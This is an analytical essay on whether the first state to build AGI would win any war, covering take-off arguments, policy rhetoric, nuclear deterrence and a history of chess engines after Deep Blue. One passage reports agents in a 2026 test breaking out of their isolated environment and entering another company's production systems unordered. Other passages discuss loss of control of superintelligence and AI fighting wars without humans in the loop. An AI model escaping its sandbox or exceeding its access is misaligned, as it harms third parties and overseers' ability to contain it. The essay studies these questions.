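# Would the First State to Build Artificial General Intelligence Win Any War? The Argument, the Chess Analogy and the Evidence

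## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Some strategists, officials and AI researchers hold that the first state to build artificial general intelligence would win any war it chose to fight. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people can, from writing software to planning a military campaign. Proponents reason that a state with AGI could run millions of AI systems at once, doing analysis, engineering and hacking without rest, and that a rival without AGI could not keep up.

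A popular analogy compares war to chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Machines kept improving, and no human has since caught up with the best of them. The analogy treats war as a contest of planning, in which a state without AGI would lose even if it played well, like a grandmaster facing a computer. Computer victories at board games have also influenced governments. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of an annual report to the US Congress, Chinese commentators saw a "Sputnik moment" in 2017, when Google's program AlphaGo defeated China's top player of the board game Go. Two months later China's State Council issued a strategy to make the country a leader in AI by 2030.

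### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that change the claim. Billy Perrigo's Time article *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes a system that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. The commission's definition starts with systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and then adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would give a state an enormous supply of skilled labour. One that beats the sharpest minds at every task is closer to superintelligence, or AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A reader could accept that superintelligence would win wars and still doubt that AGI would.

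The White House's *Lead the World in SI* page apparently uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the phrase in a recent American speech or press release may refer only to current systems.

A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including nuclear powers, with losses the winner would accept. A state that could beat a nuclear power only by losing several of its own cities would have the stronger forces but not a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

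Nuclear powers are the hardest case because several of them have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines and mobile launchers provide this capability because an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at about the same time to prevent retaliation.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology to other states and through a state's own economy and armed forces. A state's lead is the time a rival needs to reach the capability that state has now. Fast diffusion abroad shortens the lead, and slow diffusion at home uses it up before the leading state's forces have changed much. A state that wants to win a war with AGI therefore needs the technology to spread slowly to other states and quickly through its own forces.

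### Three claims that people run together

Hardly anyone disputes that AGI would help a military. Military staffs spend much of their time on intelligence analysis, logistics, software and planning, and a machine that did this work as well as people would be useful to them.

A stronger claim is that the first state to have AGI would hold an edge for a while. This is plausible too, but the military value of that edge depends on how large it is and how long it lasts. A six-month lead in software would help little in battle if the weapons needed to exploit it take three years to build.

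The debate over decisive advantage is about a much stronger claim, that the first state to have AGI would win any conflict against any opponent. Slogans tend to blur the difference between this claim and the weaker ones. "Whoever wins AI has the best military," the investor Mark Cuban told CNBC in 2024, as Ma (2024) reported in *Fortune*. Even if Cuban is right, the state with the best military does not always win. The United States was much better equipped than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and it won neither war. Evidence for the modest claims does not establish the strong one either. If an AI system finds software flaws faster than people can, that is good evidence that AI helps in cyber operations, but it does not show whether a rival's submarines could still fire.

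### The four steps

For the first state to win any conflict, four things have to be true together.

1. The first state gains a large jump in capability. This fails if AI improves gradually, so that the first system to earn the name AGI is only slightly better than the one before it.
2. Rivals cannot match the jump in time. This fails if they build, copy or steal a comparable system, or sabotage the leader's, before the leader can use it in war.
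3. The state turns the jump into forces it can rely on. This fails if the AI behaves unpredictably, or if factories, test ranges and commanders take longer to adapt than the lead lasts.
4. Those forces defeat the rival's deterrent. This fails if enough of the rival's nuclear weapons survive to make victory cost more than the winner would accept.

People have long disagreed about whether there would be a jump at all. Perrigo describes a common belief in the leading AI companies that once an AI matches a human software engineer, a company could run a million copies of it and have a decade's worth of progress by the next morning. This is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and progress accelerates sharply. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues instead that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold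 that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage". If that is correct, "first state to build AGI" loses much of its meaning, because some states would be somewhat ahead of others but there would be no clear point at which one of them had built it.

The problem is worse because AI capability is hard to measure. *AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) notes that anyone could understand the goals of building a bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon, while no two companies or experts define "smart" the same way for AI models. A state might have AGI without knowing it, or might convince a frightened rival that it had AGI when it did not.

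The available estimates of how long rivals would need to catch up are in months. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told PolitiFact in January 2026 that a Chinese company will match the best new American model in roughly six to 18 months, and the Cipher Brief article puts the gap at two to three months. Both figures describe today's models, so they are weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, during which a gap of a few months might represent a much larger difference in capability than it does now.

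The claim also requires the leading state to field its model before a rival catches up. A Cipher Brief article argues that the US military does not need the best model, only models that have been certified, tested and built into operational systems, and adds that American vendor and model certification can take over a year. On these numbers, a rival would have an equivalent model long before the leader had finished certifying its own. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the article is arguing against current US strategy and a government in a real emergency would presumably shorten the process. Reliability is harder to speed up. An opinion piece at Common Dreams (2026) recounts how, in an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment and got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any human ordering them to. A commander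 would want to know why before giving such a system control of weapons.

The boldest suggestion for the last step is that AGI would let its owner disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal. Perrigo reports this as a possibility, and also reports that officials believe AGI would greatly speed up surveillance, military research and cyber attacks. For the claim to hold, disabling the arsenal would have to be almost certain to work, because a few surviving warheads could be enough to deter an attack.

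Since the steps have to hold together, their probabilities multiply:

P(all four) = P(jump) × P(lead lasts, given the jump) × P(reliable forces, given both) × P(deterrent fails, given all three)

Giving each factor an 80% chance produces an overall probability of about 41%, and giving each a 50% chance produces about 6%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The conditional wording also helps the proponents, because the steps are linked. A sufficiently large jump in capability would make a lead harder to close, speed up weapons production and improve the odds against hidden submarines, so someone who expects superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI can reasonably assign high values to every factor after the first. Much of the disagreement about war is therefore about how big the jump would be.

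If one step fails, the weaker claims can still be true. An AGI power might easily beat a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, since it would have no nuclear deterrent to defeat. It might also get its way by threats, without a war. But the claim that it would win "any war" includes war with a nuclear power.

### The claim in policy

American policy statements come close to making the claim. The commission's annual report, released on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that AGI was at the top. The commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing ..." AGI, referring to the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. To carry this out, it proposed multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating,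 a defence procurement label that would give the AI supply chain national priority.

The commission's reasons were more cautious than the comparison. It wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", and that AI's military applications "may provide a strategic advantage" to one side or the other in an Indo-Pacific conflict. Both are much weaker claims than that the leader would win any war. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, went a little further in an interview with Axios (2025), calling it critical for the United States to be the "first mover" on AGI. He also said that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China is. That is a good reason for urgency, but also a reason to doubt that any American lead would be long or that Washington would know its length.

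The Trump administration published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July 2025. The plan opens with a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, as one of the plan's three authors. Sacks said that the country must win the race "to remain the leading economic and military power", as Crowdfund Insider reported in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The United States already held that position when he spoke, but it could not win every war at an acceptable cost, so his statement also falls short of the full claim.

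Perrigo found no reference to AGI anywhere in the plan. Dean Ball, who worked on it as a White House adviser, told him that most people in the administration thought an intelligence explosion "overblown and unlikely to happen". The plan also says that "frontier AI systems are poorly understood", which makes them difficult to use in defence. So the officials who spoke most confidently about winning the race doubted the intelligence explosion that would make winning decisive, and acknowledged a problem with turning AI into dependable forces. The November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission still compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, as the Common Dreams piece recounts.

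President Trump gave the shortest version of the claim. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether it should. He answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He did not mention AGI or war, or explain what the winner would win. A later version of the Associated Press report quotes a more specific and more modest warning from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, that losing the American edge over China "would be a national security threat".

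This way of thinking is not confined to one party. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told Perrigo that in 2022 he began an interagency process to prepare for AGI, which included working through how the United States and China might act in a race. Sullivan drew a different lesson, that a vigorous race and serious safety work are compatible. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark rejected the race outright, calling it "a suicide race" in response to the commission's 2024 proposal. Commercial interest also plays a part. Axios traced the talk of beating China largely to the AI industry, which had direct access to the White House through Sacks. All this helps explain why politicians repeat the claim in forms too vague to check, but it doesn't bear on whether the claim is true.

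Even vague versions of the claim matter because governments may act on them. A government that expects only a temporary edge from AI has a reason to hurry, and one that expects its rival to become unbeatable has a reason to consider sabotage or a first strike, whether or not its fear is justified.

### AI in late 2026

Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists, and their forecasts differ too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected the first AGI during Trump's second term, Time reported in August 2025. According to the piece at Common Dreams, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that December that it was five to 10 years away, which would be after that term ends. The same piece reports that Amodei said AI systems in his company's lab have increasingly helped to develop the next generation of AI since about the summer of 2026.

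## The theoretical case for a decisive advantage

The writers with the strongest arguments for a decisive advantage explain how a small lead in AI could become an enormous one. Most of them write about superintelligence and treat AGI as a brief stage on the way to it.

### Bostrom on the speed of take-off

Nick Bostrom set out the basic reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long it would take to get from a machine as capable as a person to superintelligence, a transition he called the take-off. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised his three categories in *Superintelligence 6* (2014). A slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off likely but did not rule out a slow one.

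His model is a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first human researchers supply the effort. As the system gets better it supplies more of the effort itself, and Bostrom calls the point where it supplies most of it the crossover. After that, the more capable the system is, the faster it improves. In the simplest case recalcitrance stays constant and effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, which gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, growth slows.

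The speed of the take-off determines how much a lead matters. In *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) reports Bostrom's observation that leading projects in the past were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival a few months behind is almost level if the take-off lasts decades, but if it lasts weeks, the leader may have superintelligence before the rival's take-off has begun. Even a rival whose take-off is under way could be far less capable when the leader finishes.

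Bostrom also argued that people dominate other animals because of slightly better mental faculties, so a much greater intelligence should bring extreme power. The reading group's notes on that chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, mention that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the premise. One participant thought that the ability to store and pass on information, rather than general intelligence, might set humans apart.

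The leader in Bostrom's book is a project, possibly quite a small one. He expected that governments that saw an intelligence explosion coming might want to monitor such projects or take control of them, which is how a project's lead could become a state's. Grace points out that even an AI more capable than the rest of humanity combined would give nobody a strategic advantage if many different parties controlled copies of it, as usually happens when developers sell a technology. A state that wanted the advantage would have to keep its best systems out of foreign hands, and its companies would lose foreign sales.

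Grace was not persuaded that the take-off would be quick. She doubted that an AI project would soon supply most of its own inputs, and she used Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its working time. Its next improvement would then arrive 1.0005 times as fast, a gain far short of an explosion. She also compared public funding for renewable energy since the 1970s with measures of progress in the field and found surprisingly little relationship, although Bostrom's model implies that more effort should bring faster progress.

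In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) reported two further objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, which many people improve in many places, so one project could not improve its own skills far faster than the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity that also limits human minds. Brundage concluded that Bostrom had shown that an intelligence explosion was worth serious research but had hardly settled whether one would happen.

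In a reply that Grace published with her notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. His estimate applies less to a large state, which already has a sizeable share of the world's resources and would need a much smaller productivity gain to overtake everyone else.

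After Christiano's reply, the main dispute is still over the speed of the jump. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that gradual progress could be enough for a decisive advantage, without a sudden jump. He described this as one argument by analogy among many, and after feedback he promised a significantly improved version, so the post gives the claim only weak support.

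### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in more detail in June 2024, in a series of essays that later writers on both sides cite. His argument starts with the automation of AI research, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. AI researchers work on computers, so an AGI could do their job without robots or laboratories. He estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred people at a leading lab. The estimate relies on rough assumptions, for example that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and he says the exact number does not matter much.

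These automated researchers would look for better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. If the automated researchers made progress ten times as fast, it would grow by five orders of magnitude in a year, or 100,000-fold. He compares this to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, and so he thinks AGI could become superintelligence in less than a year.

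The most important objection he considers is that AI research needs experiments, and 100 million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. He replies that they would make fewer mistakes and choose their experiments better, so they could use the chips at least ten times as well as people do. He therefore expects a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in effort, which he regards as conservative. The last tenth of a researcher's job might also be hard to automate, which he thinks would cause a delay of a couple of years. The best counterargument he has heard came from a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics in the field contribute so little to progress at the leading labs if extra researchers are so valuable. The tenfold figure is a judgement backed by examples and conversations with colleagues, and the rest of his argument depends heavily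 on it.

In a later chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on military technology and solve robotics, and that robot factories would then multiply. He imagines the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade. An army would go from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and intercontinental missiles a couple of years after that.

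He illustrates what such a gap would mean in battle with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He estimates that the coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The comparison illustrates how better technology can produce better forces, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war doesn't show whether such forces could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

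Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence would probably allow a state to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before it was used, and he suggests several ways. Better sensors could find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage the weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and some method that nobody has yet imagined might switch the weapons off remotely. As evidence for missile defence he mentions Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99% of which the defenders intercepted, though the same rate against 300 nuclear missiles would let three through.

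He acknowledges that "we don't know the limits of science" or the frictions that could slow things down, but believes a decisive advantage requires no "godlike" advance. He also doubts that the United States would keep its lead without a change of course. In 2024 he thought security at American labs was so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or the finished AGI itself, and then start its own intelligence explosion. He therefore thought the first state to build AGI might have no lead at all unless it guarded its labs much better.

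### Routes from AI to military power

Some of the ways AI might produce military power need a longer lead than others. Cyber attack needs the shortest because it requires no factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down other countries' armed forces by hacking alone, before superintelligence was widely deployed. This supports his claim that a lead of only months might be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion.

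New weapons take longer because even a clever designer needs time to design and build them. Drawing on Aschenbrenner and a paper from the research organisation RAND, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction, defences against such weapons, and "fog-of-war machines" that would make battlefield information untrustworthy. Defences matter because a state that could stop a retaliatory strike would no longer need to fear one.

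Mass-produced drones depend more on industry than on invention, and proponents can point to production that already exists. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, writes in his essay *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026) that Ukraine makes eight million drones a year with an economy 1/125 the size of America's. He infers that American industry, once geared for war, could make hundreds of millions without AGI having to remake the economy first. That makes an early advantage more plausible but weakens its link with AGI, because a rival with a large industrial base could build drones in similar numbers.

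AGI would also improve planning and speed up command, which are Lacey's focus. He predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles of a war. He thinks any armed force that keeps people "in the loop" (approving each decision) or "on the loop" (supervising with the power to intervene) will lose. His argument starts from systems already in use. He reports that the American system Smart Maven made targeting five times as fast and that adding Anthropic's model Claude increased the speed a further tenfold, which would make it fifty times as fast in total.

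In Lacey's scenario, AI agents attack enemy networks in the first seconds of a war while others defend their own side's data and satellites. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, then go in to find out what shoots at them, and more swarms strike the targets they find. A hierarchy of AI agents takes command. If a swarm of 10,000 drones assigned ten targets loses 1,000 against the first, agents at its level can reassign some of the other 9,000, and if it loses nearly all of them, an agent higher up can send drones from elsewhere. Meanwhile the system studies what works and reprograms itself, so that by the end of the first day it may be ten times better at fighting.

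People would still decide whether to start the war, though the system could defend itself without waiting for them. They would also write the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation is meant to achieve, which Lacey expects to run to tens of thousands of pages. Once the AI has that document, the "last order" of his title, it would need no further orders.

Lacey describes war as "always and everywhere a matter of mathematical attrition", which is close to the view behind the chess analogy. If he is right, the side that calculates better and loses less should win. But he also concedes that "the loser may refuse to accept defeat", and that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either can win, leaving soldiers to continue the war on the ground. AGI might also prove brittle when it meets something outside its training data. These concessions weaken the claim that AGI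 would win any war, because an enemy could lose every opening battle and keep fighting. The essay is also mostly about a war in which both sides have AGI, where Lacey says victory may depend on the enemy's system failing to keep up. He does not discuss how a nuclear-armed loser would respond.

### Why the strongest case concerns superintelligence

Lacey thinks there is probably no practical difference between how an advanced AGI and a superintelligence would fight, as long as the superintelligence stays aligned with its makers' intentions. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the difference is important. They oppose a race and ask what its supporters would have to believe, and they base the supporters' case on superintelligence because it is the clearest route to a decisive military advantage.

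They give two reasons for not relying on AGI. A state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case the first state to build it might not gain the most. Several narrower AI systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might also bring similar economic benefits without AGI. Katzke and Futerman extend the point to AI that transforms the economy as the Industrial Revolution did. If it spread gradually, other states could probably develop and adopt it fast enough to keep rough military parity.

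For superintelligence to be decisive, they say, two conditions must hold:

1. It must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability.
2. It must be able to undermine existing deterrents, particularly nuclear ones.

Katzke and Futerman also consider whether a leader could build a decisive advantage gradually, and they think this unlikely. The losing states would see the advantage growing and could intervene or spy long before it was complete, and gradual gains tend to spread across borders. The leap therefore has to be too fast for other states to copy or stop. Katzke and Futerman assume that these conditions hold without arguing for them, because their purpose is to show that a race would be dangerous even if its supporters were right.

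Amadori and colleagues surveyed what experts have written about advanced AI and sorted it into three doctrines. The "dominance doctrine" is the view that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. On this view, once AI does the work of AI research, a project's progress depends on how good its AI already is, so the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader then uses its AI to develop and operate weapons until it can disable its rivals with little harm to itself. Finally, it forces them to end their own AI programmes, by threat or by attack, which would make its position permanent.

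Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace of progress but expect people to lose control of superintelligence. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one state a weapon that would defeat all the others. Even people who expect AI to be very capable therefore disagree about whether AGI would win wars.

### A Chinese discussion

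Chinese military writers have also discussed the idea. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, ran a full-page article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The article uses the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids ambiguity because the usual Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI".

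Rong and Hu argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They note that many countries' great hopes for cyberwarfare now look somewhat exaggerated, but they expect AGI to be different, mainly because it would speed up science and technology. This is also the core of Aschenbrenner's argument. Rong and Hu expect autonomous weapons with AGI to be strong in attack and hard to defend against, which could make striking first the best defence. They suggest that a much weaker side might have no chance to act at all.

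Rong and Hu are less confident than the American proponents about what AGI would do for its owner. Commanders with better predictions might become overconfident and take desperate gambles, and AGI's opacity would add a new kind of "fog" to war. Keeping the decision to fire in human hands would give up much of AGI's deterrent effect, but handing it over would mean trusting machines with matters of life and death. They also think AGI would spread easily because it takes little to start using, unlike nuclear weapons. If they are right, the first state's lead would be short.

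The article consists largely of open questions and is not a statement of Chinese policy. Later Chinese military writing on AI turned to practical matters, such as how to use the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Rong and Hu end by urging readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary with AGI, so the fear of being second exists in China as well as in the United States.

### Which steps the proponents argue for

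Proponents argue most fully for the jump in capability. Bostrom gives a mechanism, and Aschenbrenner adds numbers and answers objections. Lacey offers much less, mainly the labs' own forecasts and a report that Anthropic's models already write as much as 80% of their own code. That level of coding is far stronger feedback than Grace's Google example, but writing code is only part of AI research, so it does not show that AI now does most of the work of improving itself.

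The case that rivals could not catch up rests partly on assumptions. A fast enough take-off would leave a follower far behind, but only if the leader keeps its work secret, and Aschenbrenner expected China to steal that work given the security at the time. The claim that the gap can only grow also assumes that progress never reaches a limit. If there is a limit, the leader reaches it first and the others catch up later.

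It is mostly an assumption that the state could turn the jump into forces it can rely on. Amadori and colleagues treat the belief that people will keep control of superintelligence as central to the dominance doctrine. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the leader might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, which would use up some of its lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that only very rapid progress could give a state a decisive advantage, and that rapid progress leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. So a bigger jump would help with the lead and the deterrent but could make the leader's own forces less reliable.

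Proponents have sketched how the last step, defeating the nuclear deterrent, might happen, but have not shown that it would. Aschenbrenner lists methods without estimating how many submarines or warheads would survive them. Katzke and Futerman cite only him when they say that superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrents, and Amadori and colleagues also draw heavily on his chapter. The three works together therefore offer little more support for this last step than his does alone.

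## What happened to chess engines after Deep Blue

People who use the chess analogy usually mention only that a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and that people never caught up. Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, now beat people almost every time. But when two of the best engines play each other from an even position, they usually draw. IBM, which built the first machine to beat a champion, did not stay ahead of other builders.

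### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Garry Kasparov played two matches against Deep Blue. In the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, the machine won the opening game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three games, drew two and took the match 4–2. Over the next year, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, the team improved the way the machine scored positions, hired more grandmasters as advisers and found ways to disguise its strategy.

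The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth after an early blunder, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Two wins to one is a narrow margin, and six games are too few to show which player is stronger, though IBM calls the result "a resounding victory". Kasparov objected to the conditions. He had not seen Deep Blue's recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his, and the rules let the team change the program between games.

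Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It examined its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then scored the final positions and picked the move that led to the best result against good defence. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means examining 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this number by abandoning a move as soon as the program finds a reply that makes it worse than a move already examined. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, it needs only about 2 × 35³ positions, or 86,000, to reach the same answer.

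Deep Blue used this method to examine about 200 million positions a second. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the hardware he helped to design, in which 30 processors controlled 480 special-purpose chess chips. (IBM's page gives 32 processors.) A general-purpose computer needed up to 40,000 instructions to process one position, while each chip processed at least two million positions a second. Together, the chips could in principle have examined about a billion positions a second, five times the speed that IBM reports. Dividing one search among hundreds of chips leaves some idle and makes others repeat work.

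Hsu added that anyone willing to spend the money could build a machine more than a hundred times faster with the same chips. IBM instead refused Kasparov's demand for another match, dismantled Deep Blue and gave it to the Smithsonian in Washington. The company gave up its lead by choice, and nobody knows how long it could have kept it.

### From a supercomputer to a phone

The best human players stayed competitive for several years. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player, 5–3, but Anand won the part of the match played at tournament speed. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. The programs in all three drawn matches ran on computers that anyone could buy.

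Engines pulled ahead of the best human players in 2004 and 2005. They beat teams of grandmasters 8½–3½ and 8–4 in Bilbao, and Hydra, a machine with 64 processors and custom hardware, beat the world's seventh-ranked player, Michael Adams, 5½–½. On 21 November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat the program Fritz, the last known win by a person against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik, still the champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz without winning a game, and in one game he overlooked that it could checkmate him on the next move. Asked about further matches, the computer scientist Monty Newborn said the science was done.

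The usual date for the end of human competition is about eight years too early. The usual account of what happened afterwards is right, and the hardware needed for champion-level chess shrank just as dramatically.

| Date | Machine | Positions per second | Result | Years since Deep Blue's win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Deep Blue, with 30 processors and 480 chess chips | 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | 0 |
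| December 2006 | Deep Fritz, on one computer with two Intel processors | 8 million | Beat Kramnik 4–2 | 9½ |
| August 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, on an HTC mobile phone | Under 20,000 | Won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw | 12¼ |

Top-level chess moved from a unique supercomputer to a phone in a little over 12 years. The phone examined fewer than one ten-thousandth as many positions a second as Deep Blue, so faster chips cannot explain the change. Programmers had found better ways to decide which moves to ignore and to judge the positions that remained. The phone's results in Buenos Aires corresponded to a rating of 2898, higher than any human player has ever held. That rating is imprecise because the phone played only ten games, and the comparison with Deep Blue is rough because its opponents were also much weaker than Kasparov.

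In November 2008, volunteers released the first version of Stockfish, a strong, free chess engine based on an earlier program by the Norwegian programmer Tord Romstad. Stockfish is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change its code, and it now runs on phones and in web browsers. In January 2020 its developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. No champion has played such a match.

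Ratings give another measure of the gap. The Elo system, used for both people and engines, predicts the share of the points a player will score from the difference D between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point rating advantage predicts a score of 64%, and a 400-point advantage predicts 91%. In late 2026 CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines, rated Stockfish at about 3650. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The difference predicts that Stockfish would score almost 99% against Carlsen at his peak. This is only a guide, because engines earn their ratings against other engines and the two scales don't line up exactly, but nobody seriously doubts that the contest is one-sided.

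### How the lead changed hands

Deep Blue never played another engine after 1997, so later engines did not have to beat it. They competed with one another, and since 2010 the main competition has been the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where each season's two best engines play a long match called the superfinal. Between December 2013 and July 2020 the title changed hands ten times among four engines: Houdini, Komodo, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. Copying may have helped some engines catch up. The organisers later banned several engines, including Houdini and the earlier champion Rybka, over allegations of plagiarism, and cancelled the title that Houdini won in 2017.

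The biggest shock came from outside this group in December 2017, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a program called AlphaZero. Until then, programmers had written the rules that engines like Stockfish used to judge a position, such as how much a safe king was worth. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to judge positions by playing against itself, using a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers as it learns. It trained for nine hours on Google's own AI chips and reached Stockfish's level after four. In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

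Romstad and others objected that the match had handicapped Stockfish. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, although Stockfish's developers had worked hard on how it decides when to spend more time. Stockfish also had little memory for storing positions it had already examined, and the version was a year old. The two programs ran on such different hardware that nobody could say what an equal match would be. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match with more normal time limits, which met some of these objections. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. It was clearly stronger than Stockfish 8, but by about 50 Elo points instead of the 100 that the first match had suggested.

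By January 2020, Stockfish's developers reported that their engine was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. This suggests that Stockfish had overtaken AlphaZero in about two years, although gains measured against an engine's older versions often shrink against other opponents. Nobody could check, because DeepMind never released AlphaZero.

Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero's method from DeepMind's published description as an open-source engine called Leela Chess Zero. Leela lost the TCEC superfinal to Stockfish by one point in February 2019. It became champion that May by winning the next superfinal 53½–46½, 17 months after DeepMind announced the method.

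Stockfish's developers then adopted neural networks too. Leela evaluated positions more accurately than Stockfish, but it was slower, examined far fewer positions and needed graphics chips to run at full strength. In 2020 Stockfish's developers borrowed a design from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It uses a network small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and because a single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. In 2023 the developers removed the hand-written rules for evaluating positions.

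Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the one that ended in July 2020. In the latest superfinal it beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 to win its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. This is the best evidence in chess that a lead can last, especially since Stockfish's developers give their code away. But their testing system, Fishtest, gives them an advantage that is hard to copy. It uses volunteers' computers to play tens of thousands of games to test a proposed change, and by late 2026 it had played more than 10 billion games. Stockfish also benefits from its rival's work. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a network trained on positions scored by a Leela network.

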